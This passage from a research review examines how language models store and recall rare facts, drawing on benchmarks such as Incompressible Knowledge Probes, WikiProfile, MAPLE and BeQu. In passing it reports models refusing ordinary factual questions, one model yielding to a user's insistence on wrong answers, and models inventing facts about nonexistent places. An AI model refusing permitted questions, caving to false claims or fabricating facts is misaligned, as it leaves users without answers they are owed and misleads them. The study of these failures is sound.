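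The bound is also less useful for predicting the error rate of a particular model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treated the inequality as an exact equation and found that the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Miscalibration is hard to measure because it depends on the true distribution of facts, which is usually unknown. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original bound guarantees nothing if the corpus is too large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

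### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

If storing facts takes parameters, the number of obscure facts a model knows should roughly indicate its size. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates the size of undisclosed models this way. It has 1,400 questions in seven equal tiers. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author.

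Six "landmark" models define the tiers, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that every landmark misses. After removing 89 questions with ambiguous names or a wrong answer, Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted the line

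A = α · log₁₀ N + β

where A is accuracy averaged over the tiers and N is the number of parameters in billions. The fit has an R² of 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points.

Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the parameter count that matches its accuracy on the line. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

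Li also asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. They do better on reasoning tests. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. On Li's questions, the gain was 0.13 points a month across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That range includes both no gain and a gain of 4 points a year, roughly what a model gets from being 1.8 times as large.

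The founding-year questions also help to separate the effect of a fact's frequency from that of its subject's fame. For subjects with Wikipedia articles in 16 or more languages, models answered 73% of questions asking for the subject's name but only 47% of those asking for a year. For subjects with articles in five languages or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that nearly every document about a famous bridge gives its name, but few give the year it opened. Models did about 22 points worse on the opening years of bridges than predicted from the number of languages, though there were only 20 such questions. They did about 20 points better than predicted on the founding years of journals, possibly because bibliographies are full of journal names and dates.

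### How far to trust the probes

Part of the close fit comes from how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one didn't, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Li's reason is that such questions are probably ambiguous, but some of them must ask about facts that the smaller model happened to learn and the larger one didn't. Without those questions, accuracy has to rise with size among the landmarks, and it probably rises more smoothly among similar models too. Four of the five open landmarks are Qwen models.

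Li refitted the line with each model left out in turn, and R² hardly changed, at 0.907. But Li had still used the same landmarks to choose the questions. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected to be hard for models, is a better check because its questions were chosen without Li's landmarks. Among ten open models with published scores, size explained 90% of the variation in SimpleQA results, and the gain over time was only 0.03 points a month. Ten models is a small sample, but the result suggests that the main trend is real.

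The hardest tier is less reliable than the rest because questions with wrong reference answers end up there alongside questions about obscure facts. When Li corrected the reference answers to five questions, all five moved from tier 7 to tier 5.

Models that often decline to answer also look smaller than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of the tier 5 questions, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and refused 85% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 may well know as much as its predecessor, but we can't tell from its score.

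The size estimates are the weakest part. The first version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two LessWrong users, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code did not match the paper. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, so small models, which guess a lot, should have scored below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the code reset them to zero. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to model size, so a high score implied an enormous model.

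Sturb and LawrenceC removed the reset and 131 questions that they judged ambiguous or wrong, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper and its code in about four days. The revised version takes no points off for wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion. The finding about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it with several changes to the models and the scoring, and the gain stayed close to zero each time.

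### The quadrillion-parameter forecast

For their forecast, Kandpal and colleagues plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98). They extended the line until it reached the accuracy of people or of a strong system trained for the task. They estimate in their introduction that this would take about a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), but in the detailed section they give more than a quintillion (10¹⁸), a thousand times as many.

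Models now answer many obscure questions at a tiny fraction of either size. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% of Li's tier 6 questions, all of which Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, had missed. The top of Li's estimated range for GPT-5.5 is about 15 trillion parameters, less than one-sixtieth of a quadrillion. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 76.4% on FACTS Parametric, where five other models had missed every question. The comparison is indirect because Kandpal and colleagues used different questions, but the gap is too large for the forecast to hold.

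The prediction was probably wrong partly because the trend was linear only over the observed range. Li found that accuracy on a single tier follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until models reach a certain size, then rising quickly and leveling off. Someone who has seen only the low part of the curve will expect extremely slow progress.

Li's own data can produce the same mistake. Among the open models, tier 6 accuracy rose by only 7.7 points for each tenfold increase in size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% on that tier without extended reasoning. A straight line from there wouldn't reach GPT-5.5's 67.4% until about 6 quintillion parameters. (The way Li chose the tier also contributes to this, since it excludes everything that Kimi K2.5 knew.)

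Training data has grown as well, so a fact that was rare in BLOOM's corpus may no longer be rare. When Kandpal and colleagues wrote, the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the longest training run reached 11.1 trillion tokens. If a corpus becomes 30 times larger and the count for each fact grows with it, that growth alone would raise accuracy by about 15 percentage points under the trend from 2023.

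Su and colleagues also find some signs that long training helps with particular kinds of knowledge. They compared eight models trained on web pages from different years and identified the test items whose predicted probability varied most from year to year. Other models tended to improve on these items late in training, and finished 7.3 points higher on them than on the stable items. Adjusting for several measures of difficulty reduced the gap to 1.4 points. This is only weak evidence about rare facts, because the adjusted gap is small and year-to-year variation doesn't measure rarity.

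### Making a model study its documents

Kandpal and colleagues assumed that developers would keep training models in roughly the same way, though they mentioned alternatives such as repeating the data more often or changing the training objective. Later work has shown how much the training method matters.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training data. Given a document, the model first proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or linking a new fact to something familiar. It then applies each method to the document.

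They tested this on 3,449 SimpleQA questions that had a Wikipedia page among their sources. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on those pages or on text generated from them, using about 4 billion words for each method.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| Repeating the original pages | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
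| Active Reading, given the type of test | 66.3% |
| No extra training, but the source documents in the prompt | 65.9% |

Only the last row is open-book, so Active Reading brought the model's closed-book score up to its open-book score. Repeating the pages exposed the model to the facts many times, but it still answered five out of six questions wrong. Lin and colleagues checked how many of the answers to a sample of 100 questions appeared in each method's text. Every method's text soon covered most of the answers, and the question-and-answer method's text covered the most. Active Reading's text was more varied, which they think explains its advantage.

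The 66% comes from a favorable setup, because the model was trained only on the pages the test covered, roughly 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many other pages, accuracy fell substantially, though the total was still under 2% of Wikipedia. Raising the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and mixing in much more ordinary web text restored the lost accuracy.

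They then applied the method to all 6 million articles and produced a trillion tokens of study text, about 167,000 per article. The final model, WikiExpert-8B, trained four times on this text and a trillion tokens of ordinary data, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. Its score on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, WikiExpert improved by only 2 to 4 points and remained well behind both larger models.

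In WikiExpert, a change in training brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to one with over 80 times as many parameters, at least on SimpleQA. This suggests that size alone does not determine how much a model can know. Li's finding that newer models know no more than older ones of the same size may partly reflect how developers have chosen to train them. Still, WikiExpert's score of 23.5% is far from mastery of Wikipedia, although at 2 bits per parameter the model should have had room for it.

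### Giving rare facts their own parameters

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself so that text on other subjects would not keep overwriting rare facts. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each group has its own block of parameters in a large memory bank. For each document or question, the system finds the matching groups and attaches their blocks to a small main model. Each block learns only from documents in its own group, while the main model learns from every document.

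The most striking result comes from a narrow test of whether models can name the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. For the elements that appear least often in the training data, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right. With attached memory equal to about 10% of its size, it got 83%. This group has only about 24 elements, so the improvement is from about 4 correct answers to about 20.

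The gains were smaller on a broader set of seven tests that call for specific knowledge. With memory, a 160-million-parameter model rose from 34.1% to 40.3%, and a 410-million-parameter model rose from 40.9% to 45.9%. The versions with memory had also trained for longer, but that explains little of the gain, since a 410-million-parameter model with the same amount of training and no memory scored 41.1%. When Pouransari and colleagues gave the smaller model a general-purpose memory block of the same size instead of one matched to the question, it scored 35.7%, so most of its improvement came from fetching the right block.

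The method reduces the amount of fast memory needed, but not the number of parameters used to store facts. The 160-million-parameter model draws on a bank of 4.6 billion parameters, nearly 29 times its own size, and with it performs about as well as an ordinary model of 410 million. The device running the model can keep most of the bank in slower storage and load only the 18 million parameters needed for a given question.

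## Facts in the corpus that models still fail to recall

Even when a training corpus states a fact in a plain sentence, the model often fails to answer a question about it. For MAPLE, Joo and colleagues measured how often this happens with the OLMo 2 models, whose training corpus is public. They collected 3,254 facts, each with a single right answer, from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia. For each fact, they looked for a sentence in the article that names both the subject and the answer. They used a program to check that the sentence states the right relation, then searched the corpus for that exact sentence with the Infini-gram search engine. Of the 3,254 facts, 1,303 passed every check.

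The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 46.9% of these questions correctly closed-book, and the 32-billion-parameter model answered 63.2%. The smaller model therefore missed 692 facts that appear word for word in its corpus.

When a model fails to recall a fact in its training corpus, either it never encoded the fact or it encoded it but can't retrieve it. Checking the corpus can't show which. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark for distinguishing the two cases.

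### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

WikiProfile has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

Two of the ten tasks test encoding. In both, the model gets the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In the first task, it continues the text, which breaks off just before Paterson's name. In the second, a question asking for the bassist follows the same text. Calderon and colleagues reason that if a model can't produce the name even in conditions close to its training, it probably hasn't stored the fact.

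Four more questions test recall without the lead-in. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson helped to form. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in conversational English. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, each with and without thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before the answer. Every model answered every question eight times, and an LLM judge graded the roughly 4.5 million responses. The grade for a question q is

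g(q) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

The formula leaves out responses that are too vague to grade. If a model says "Bobby Paterson" five times, names another musician twice and gives one vague reply, its grade is 5/7, or about 0.71.

A model encodes a fact if, without thinking, its grade is above 0.5 on *at least one* of the two lead-in tasks. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on *all four* of the direct and reverse questions. This standard for knowing is much stricter than the usual one, which requires only a correct answer to a single question.

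Together, these tests sort facts into five profiles. The table shows what each profile would mean for the band and, for three models, the percentage of all facts that fit it.

| Profile | Names Paterson after the lead-in? | Answers all four questions? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
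| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%.) By this measure, the strongest models missed far more facts because they failed to recall them than because they hadn't encoded them.

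Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But some of that rise is automatic, because a model can have a recall failure only on a fact it has encoded. Among the facts each model encoded, the share it recalled directly rose from 6% in the smallest version to 24%, 37% and 47% in successively larger ones, so size seems to have helped recall too, at least in this family.

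### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models have more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones, even when they have encoded both. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The recall gap was more than 25 percentage points in several other frontier models.

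Multiplying the encoding and recall rates shows how much each contributes to the gap between popular and rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro both encoded and recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones, a gap of 24 points. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones but recalled them no better, the gap would still have been 21 points. Encoding matters much more for the smaller Gemma models. This may be why older studies of weaker models treated rare facts mainly as a storage problem.

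Models also did worse when a question reversed the order of the article. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Researchers call this the reversal curse, where a model that learned "A is B" often can't answer "A" when asked about B. The disadvantage disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one.

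That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model given four band names could recall the bassist of each and pick the band that matches Paterson. This requires only the direct association from band to bassist, so the model could answer correctly without having stored an association from Paterson to Love and Money.

### Does the scoring rule create the gap?

A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but all four to know it. Suppose that every test were equally hard, that a model passed each with a probability of 90%, and that the results were independent. It would encode

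1 − 0.1² = 99%

of the facts and know

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of them. Those figures are close to GPT-5's real results, even though in this example the lead-in makes no difference at all. Real results aren't independent, because a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the next. If the results always agreed, both figures would be 90% and there would be no gap.

In the published figures, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed at least one question on the other 35%. It failed a direct question on about 17% of encoded facts and a reverse question on 26%. These add up to 43%, which is 8 points more than 35%, so it must have failed in both directions on roughly 8% of the facts and in only one direction on the other 27%.

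If only direct questions counted, GPT-5 would therefore miss 17% of its encoded facts, about half as many as under the published rule for knowing a fact. This is a fairer comparison with the encoding tasks because the direct questions require the same answer. The published rule widens the gap considerably, but 17% is still large.

Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis with other thresholds, up to a grade above 0.99. Frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts and failed to recall many of them, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5. Changing the threshold doesn't test the difference between "any" and "all", which stays the same at every threshold.

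### Can the lead-in give the answer away?

The lead-in may also help a model infer the answer, not just recall it. A hundred words about a Glasgow band greatly narrow the possible bassists, and a model with knowledge of the local music scene might work out the name.

The benchmark's design limits how often models can infer an answer from the text instead of knowing it. Calderon and colleagues told the model that selected the facts to reject answers that were easy to guess, such as "South Africa" in a sentence that had just placed an airline in Johannesburg. They also turned thinking off for the encoding tasks. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts with the same lead-ins, so the text alone doesn't reveal most answers. But a stronger model knows more about related subjects and could infer more. A better check would use articles written after a model's training data ended, because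 the model could only get those answers by inference.

Models can also fail to recall a word until they are given its first letter. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the words. If a model failed 21 times, they told it the word's first letter and tried again. Qwen2.5-72B, given a definition of "unilateralism", answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered correctly in 20 of 20 tries, compared with none of 20 further tries without the letter. Across the English words, giving the right letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over retrying without a letter, and giving a wrong letter lowered it.

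The models had evidently learned these words, so they didn't fail simply because they lacked the knowledge. But Xia and colleagues say their controls can't distinguish retrieving a word from searching among the words that fit the letter and the definition. The WikiProfile lead-in is a much richer clue than one letter, so the same doubt applies more strongly there.

Some evidence of unexpressed knowledge doesn't depend on clues. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 answers from a model to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, and added the correct answer if it was missing. A simple classifier, trained on other questions, then scored each answer using the model's internal state. They compared the classifier's rankings with rankings based on the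 probabilities the model gave to the words in each answer.

The internal scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, with an average relative advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. These rankings suggest that the weights held some information about the facts. But judging a candidate answer is easier than producing it, so we can't assume that a user could ever get these answers out of the model.

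### Wikipedia is a favorable case

The encoding rates of 95% to 98% apply to facts that models had an unusually good chance to learn. Even the least-read pages in WikiProfile are Wikipedia articles with an opening paragraph of at least 50 words. A fact that appears only on a parish website is probably much less likely to be in the weights. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other sources.

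*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes how the Russian company Yandex examined the same question for its own model. A small model with a search tool did far better on short factual questions than a larger one without search, so the answers were available online. The developers retrieved the top five pages for each question and checked whether the useful ones were in their corpus. Only 35% of the useful pages were in the final version. Filters had removed another 24%, and the developers had never collected the remaining 41%. Missing text was still a major problem for pages from the web at large.

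One study tested how well models learn facts that are present in the training data by training on encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers. Repeating the pages gave a score of 59.5% on a Wikipedia-based test. Adding rewritten versions and question-and-answer pairs raised the score by 6.9 points, although the underlying facts were the same. A model can therefore fail to learn a fact either because developers left out the page or because they presented it in a form that the model learns poorly from.

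### Why thinking helps

In WikiProfile, models trained to think used thinking to recover between 40% and 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. GPT-5 recovered 64%. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

Naming a bassist seems to take no reasoning, so it is unclear why thinking helps. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might produce more varied answers, some of which happen to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model find a fact it has stored. They rejected the first explanation for models trained to think, because thinking also made those models more consistent. It made the Gemma models, which think only because the prompt tells them to, less consistent.

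They favor the third explanation because thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. This is reasonable evidence, but the comparison group is small for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 such facts, and they are probably so obscure that the model also lacked the related facts needed to infer them.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what thinking contributes by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra computation seems to help by itself. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and on SimpleQA, results got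 worse beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as ordinary text with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of a similar length. For example, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, and with filler it named the seventh, but it answered correctly after reading its own list of the earlier kings.

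The question about the king of Nepal is a slightly imperfect example, because finding the tenth item on a list requires counting as well as recall. But most of the questions didn't require counting, and thinking didn't help more on questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones.

False facts in a model's thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of the gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with false facts were still right less often, but the difference was smaller.

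*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could by default, and that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can improve their recall.

### Getting a stored fact out

MAPLE compares six ways of getting facts out of a model without changing its weights. For each method, Joo and colleagues report how many previously missed questions the model now gets right and how many it previously got right and now gets wrong, two effects that simple accuracy can hide.

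Two of the methods are prompts. The RECITE prompt contains examples of recalling a relevant passage before answering, and the GenRead prompt is an instruction to write some background first. The others change the model's calculations. For instance, ITI shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with truthful answers, and DeCoRe adjusts the model's word probabilities. The table gives results for OLMo 2.

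| Method | Accuracy, 7B | Misses recovered, 7B | Correct answers lost, 7B | Accuracy, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | – | – | 63.2% |
| ITI | 47.9% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 63.4% |
| DeCoRe | 46.9% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 63.6% |
| GenRead | 52.7% | 19.9% | 10.3% | 66.7% |
| RECITE | 56.3% | 23.3% | 6.4% | 69.4% |

With the 7B model, RECITE recovered 161 facts and lost 39. Some of the 161 were easy to recover because the model's first choice was wrong but at least one of 20 random tries would have been right. Joo and colleagues call these shallow failures. The figures imply that 218 of the 692 misses were shallow and that the model got the other 474 wrong on every try. RECITE recovered about half of the shallow failures and 10% of the other misses, while another round of random tries recovered under 1% of those other misses.

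This leaves roughly 426 facts, a third of the benchmark, that the 7B model didn't produce in 20 tries or with RECITE, even though its corpus contains all of them. Some may be in the weights and recoverable with a better prompt, but many are probably missing from a model of this size. Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters failed to encode 57% and 35% of the facts in WikiProfile, respectively.

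Writing a passage first can also strengthen a mistake. When a GenRead answer was still wrong, the first token of the right answer had become less likely than before in 75% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Models sometimes recall a fact but are marked wrong because they use a different version of the right name. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, avoided this by restricting a model's answers to names from a list. For a question about who owns a Paris Métro station, the list would contain the owners in a database, each under one standard name. At every step, the program blocks any token that doesn't continue a name on the list.

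The test used 19,137 questions, many with several right answers. It was scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. With the list, Llama 3.1 70B's F1 score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. The 8B version scored 33.0% with the list, slightly more than the 70B model without it.

El Hamdani and colleagues take this to show that ordinary tests underestimate models' knowledge. Part of the improvement surely comes from fairer matching, but the list also removes wrong answers. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the model answered "marble" without the list and "Tuckahoe marble" with it. The model may have learned the exact stone, or it may have learned only that the arch is marble and chosen the marble option from the list. An LLM judge that accepted different wordings of the unrestricted answers would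 help separate the two effects.

### What the conversation does to recall

A model can also lose access to a fact during a conversation, with no change to its weights. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) began with questions that a model had answered correctly when they were worded in two ways. A simulated user then insisted on a particular wrong answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions.

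In a more tightly controlled follow-up on 46 such cases, they repeated the original question and told the model to ignore any earlier claims. The model got 16 right with the whole argument still in the conversation and 42 right when a neutral exchange replaced it. The fact was clearly available to the model in most of these cases, but the earlier text kept it from answering. The difference was statistically reliable only for Llama, not for the Qwen or DeepSeek models.

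The evidence on question wording is mixed. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing article-like with conversational questions and found no significant difference. Those tests compare average success over many facts, so rewording could still help with some facts and hurt with others. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between original and new wording in a controlled test of 47 cases, though a sample that small would miss a moderate effect.

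Yandex's developers asked one version of their model, in awkward Russian, how long crows incubate their eggs, and it replied with the number of eggs. When they put two short, unrelated questions and answers before the question, the model correctly answered 18 to 19 days. They traced the error to an ambiguous, similarly worded question in the training data. The error went away when they trained the model on more varied versions of the same material.

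## Tests built from sources outside Wikipedia

WikiProfile's facts all come from Wikipedia articles. To test models on other knowledge, researchers have taken subjects and questions from chat logs, discarded web pages, professional forums and trade registers. They then need another way to decide which answers are right.

Answers taken from sources outside Wikipedia can be hard to check. A page that states when a driving school opened may be wrong, and there may be no second page to check it against. Requiring a second source makes the answers more reliable but excludes the rarest facts, which appear on only one page.

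### Subjects that people asked chatbots about

For their 2024 benchmark WildHallucinations, Zhao and colleagues took names from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots. One language model picked out the names, and another checked them and dropped any with more than one meaning. The researchers then searched Google for each name and collected up to ten web pages as evidence, of which about six remained after they removed unusable ones. They dropped names with no usable pages, which excluded the most obscure subjects from the test.

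That left 7,917 subjects, and for 52% of them the evidence included no Wikipedia page. A few of these subjects may have had a Wikipedia article that didn't appear in the top ten search results.

Fifteen models then wrote a paragraph about each subject. A program split each paragraph into single claims, looked for relevant passages in the evidence, and had a language model decide whether the passages supported each claim. The first of the two scores, WildFactScore, is

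supported claims / all claims

for each response, averaged over the responses in which the model didn't decline to answer. The second, WildFactScore-Strict, gives a response 1 point if every claim is supported, and 0 if any claim is unsupported or the model declines.

Declining to answer affects the two scores very differently. Claude 3 Haiku answered for only 73% of the subjects and had the highest WildFactScore of the 15 models. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led by six points on the strict score. To compare models on equal terms, Zhao and colleagues also scored five of them on only the subjects that all five had answered. All figures in the table are percentages.

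| Model | Subjects answered | Claims supported | Claims supported, shared subjects | Fully supported responses, shared subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95.5 | 92.3 | 95.1 | 39.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.2 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 39.0 |

On the shared subjects, GPT-4o moves ahead of Haiku, and GPT-3.5 gains almost five points and draws level with it. Haiku's lead came from skipping subjects that the other models got wrong. (The paper counts 5,891 shared subjects, but Haiku's response rate implies that it answered only about 5,750, so one of these figures must be slightly off.)

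The strict score has its own bias toward short answers. GPT-3.5 and Haiku have the same proportion of supported claims on the shared subjects, but GPT-3.5 has more fully supported responses. Its responses averaged 22 claims, and Haiku's 27. If each claim independently had a 93.7% chance of being supported, 24% of 22-claim responses and 17% of 27-claim responses would be fully supported. The real figures are higher because mistakes cluster in certain subjects.

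### The gap between subjects with and without a page

Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. All eight had clearly lower strict scores on the subjects without one, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most.

The gap probably exists because models know less about these subjects. But there may also be less evidence about them for the program to check against, in which case it would reject more true claims. On the strict score, one wrongly rejected claim can turn a 1 into a 0. Zhao and colleagues read the claims that the program had marked unsupported for 50 subjects, and found that between 19% and 27% of them, depending on the model, weren't mistakes. More than a tenth were retrieval errors, where the program hadn't found the relevant passage. They report these rates by model and not by type of subject, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes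 from the checking.

Web search did not always help. Zhao and colleagues tested the four models that could search both with and without it. Three did better with search, but Perplexity's Sonar-Large did worse. With search, Sonar-Large also scored below Llama-3-70B, the model it was built on. Models with search held up better on rare names, with rarity measured by perplexity. But even with search, the two Command R models were less accurate on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

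In 119 unsupported claims from the Command R models, the most common problem was that the model had retrieved the right text but not followed it (44%). Irrelevant search results explained only 4%. Another 18% involved web pages that contradicted each other. For example, one page listed a Microsoft researcher as an assistant managing director and another listed her as a deputy managing director. WildHallucinations, which relies on the open web to judge what is true, counted some of these cases as errors.

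### Asking for everything a model knows

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested 20 newer models in September and October 2026 with a similar open-ended method. They argue that a fixed list of questions can only test what its writers thought to ask, which they call availability bias. Their benchmark, BeQu, gives the model a subject and instructs it to return every fact it can about that subject, as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object.

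BeQu's real subjects are 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia titles, so it can't update the comparison between subjects with and without a page. Most of its evidence does come from elsewhere. For each subject, Giordano and Razniewski collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A language model extracted an average of 110 reference facts per subject, about 17 from Wikipedia and the rest from the web results. With these they could measure how much a model leaves out, which WildHallucinations did not do:

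precision = the model's statements that the documents support / all the model's statements

recall = reference facts that follow from the model's statements / all reference facts

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1, at 0.452, with a precision of 64.0% and the highest recall of any model, 34.9%. GPT-5.4 had a higher precision, 84.4%, but a lower recall, 26.4%. GPT-5 Nano had a precision of 92.8% but a recall of only 8.9%.

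In a separate run on nine GPT models, F1 rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, with large dips in between (GPT-5 scored 0.165). Precision stayed between 75% and 88%, so most of the improvement came from stating more facts.

Recall here depends on how often a model answers as well as on what it has learned. At its lowest reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects and had a recall of 17%. At its highest effort, it returned nothing for 15 and had a recall of 31%. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is a side effect of safety training. The prompt also lowers recall by suggesting that five or ten facts may be enough for a less popular subject.

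A subject's popularity affected the results of two of the three models tested for this. GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for subjects with fewer than 20 statements in Wikidata and 39% for those with 50 or more. Its precision hardly changed (76% and 79%), so on obscure subjects it mostly produced fewer facts rather than more false ones. But when Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait, GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

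Giordano and Razniewski checked the judge by submitting the reference facts as if a model had stated them. The judge confirmed about 91% of the facts from Wikipedia but only 56% of those from the web. The researchers attribute the difference to passages that the search missed and to web facts that were badly extracted or off topic. Either way, a model is much more likely to get credit for repeating Wikipedia than for stating something found only on an ordinary web page. The same bias could have widened the gap in WildHallucinations.

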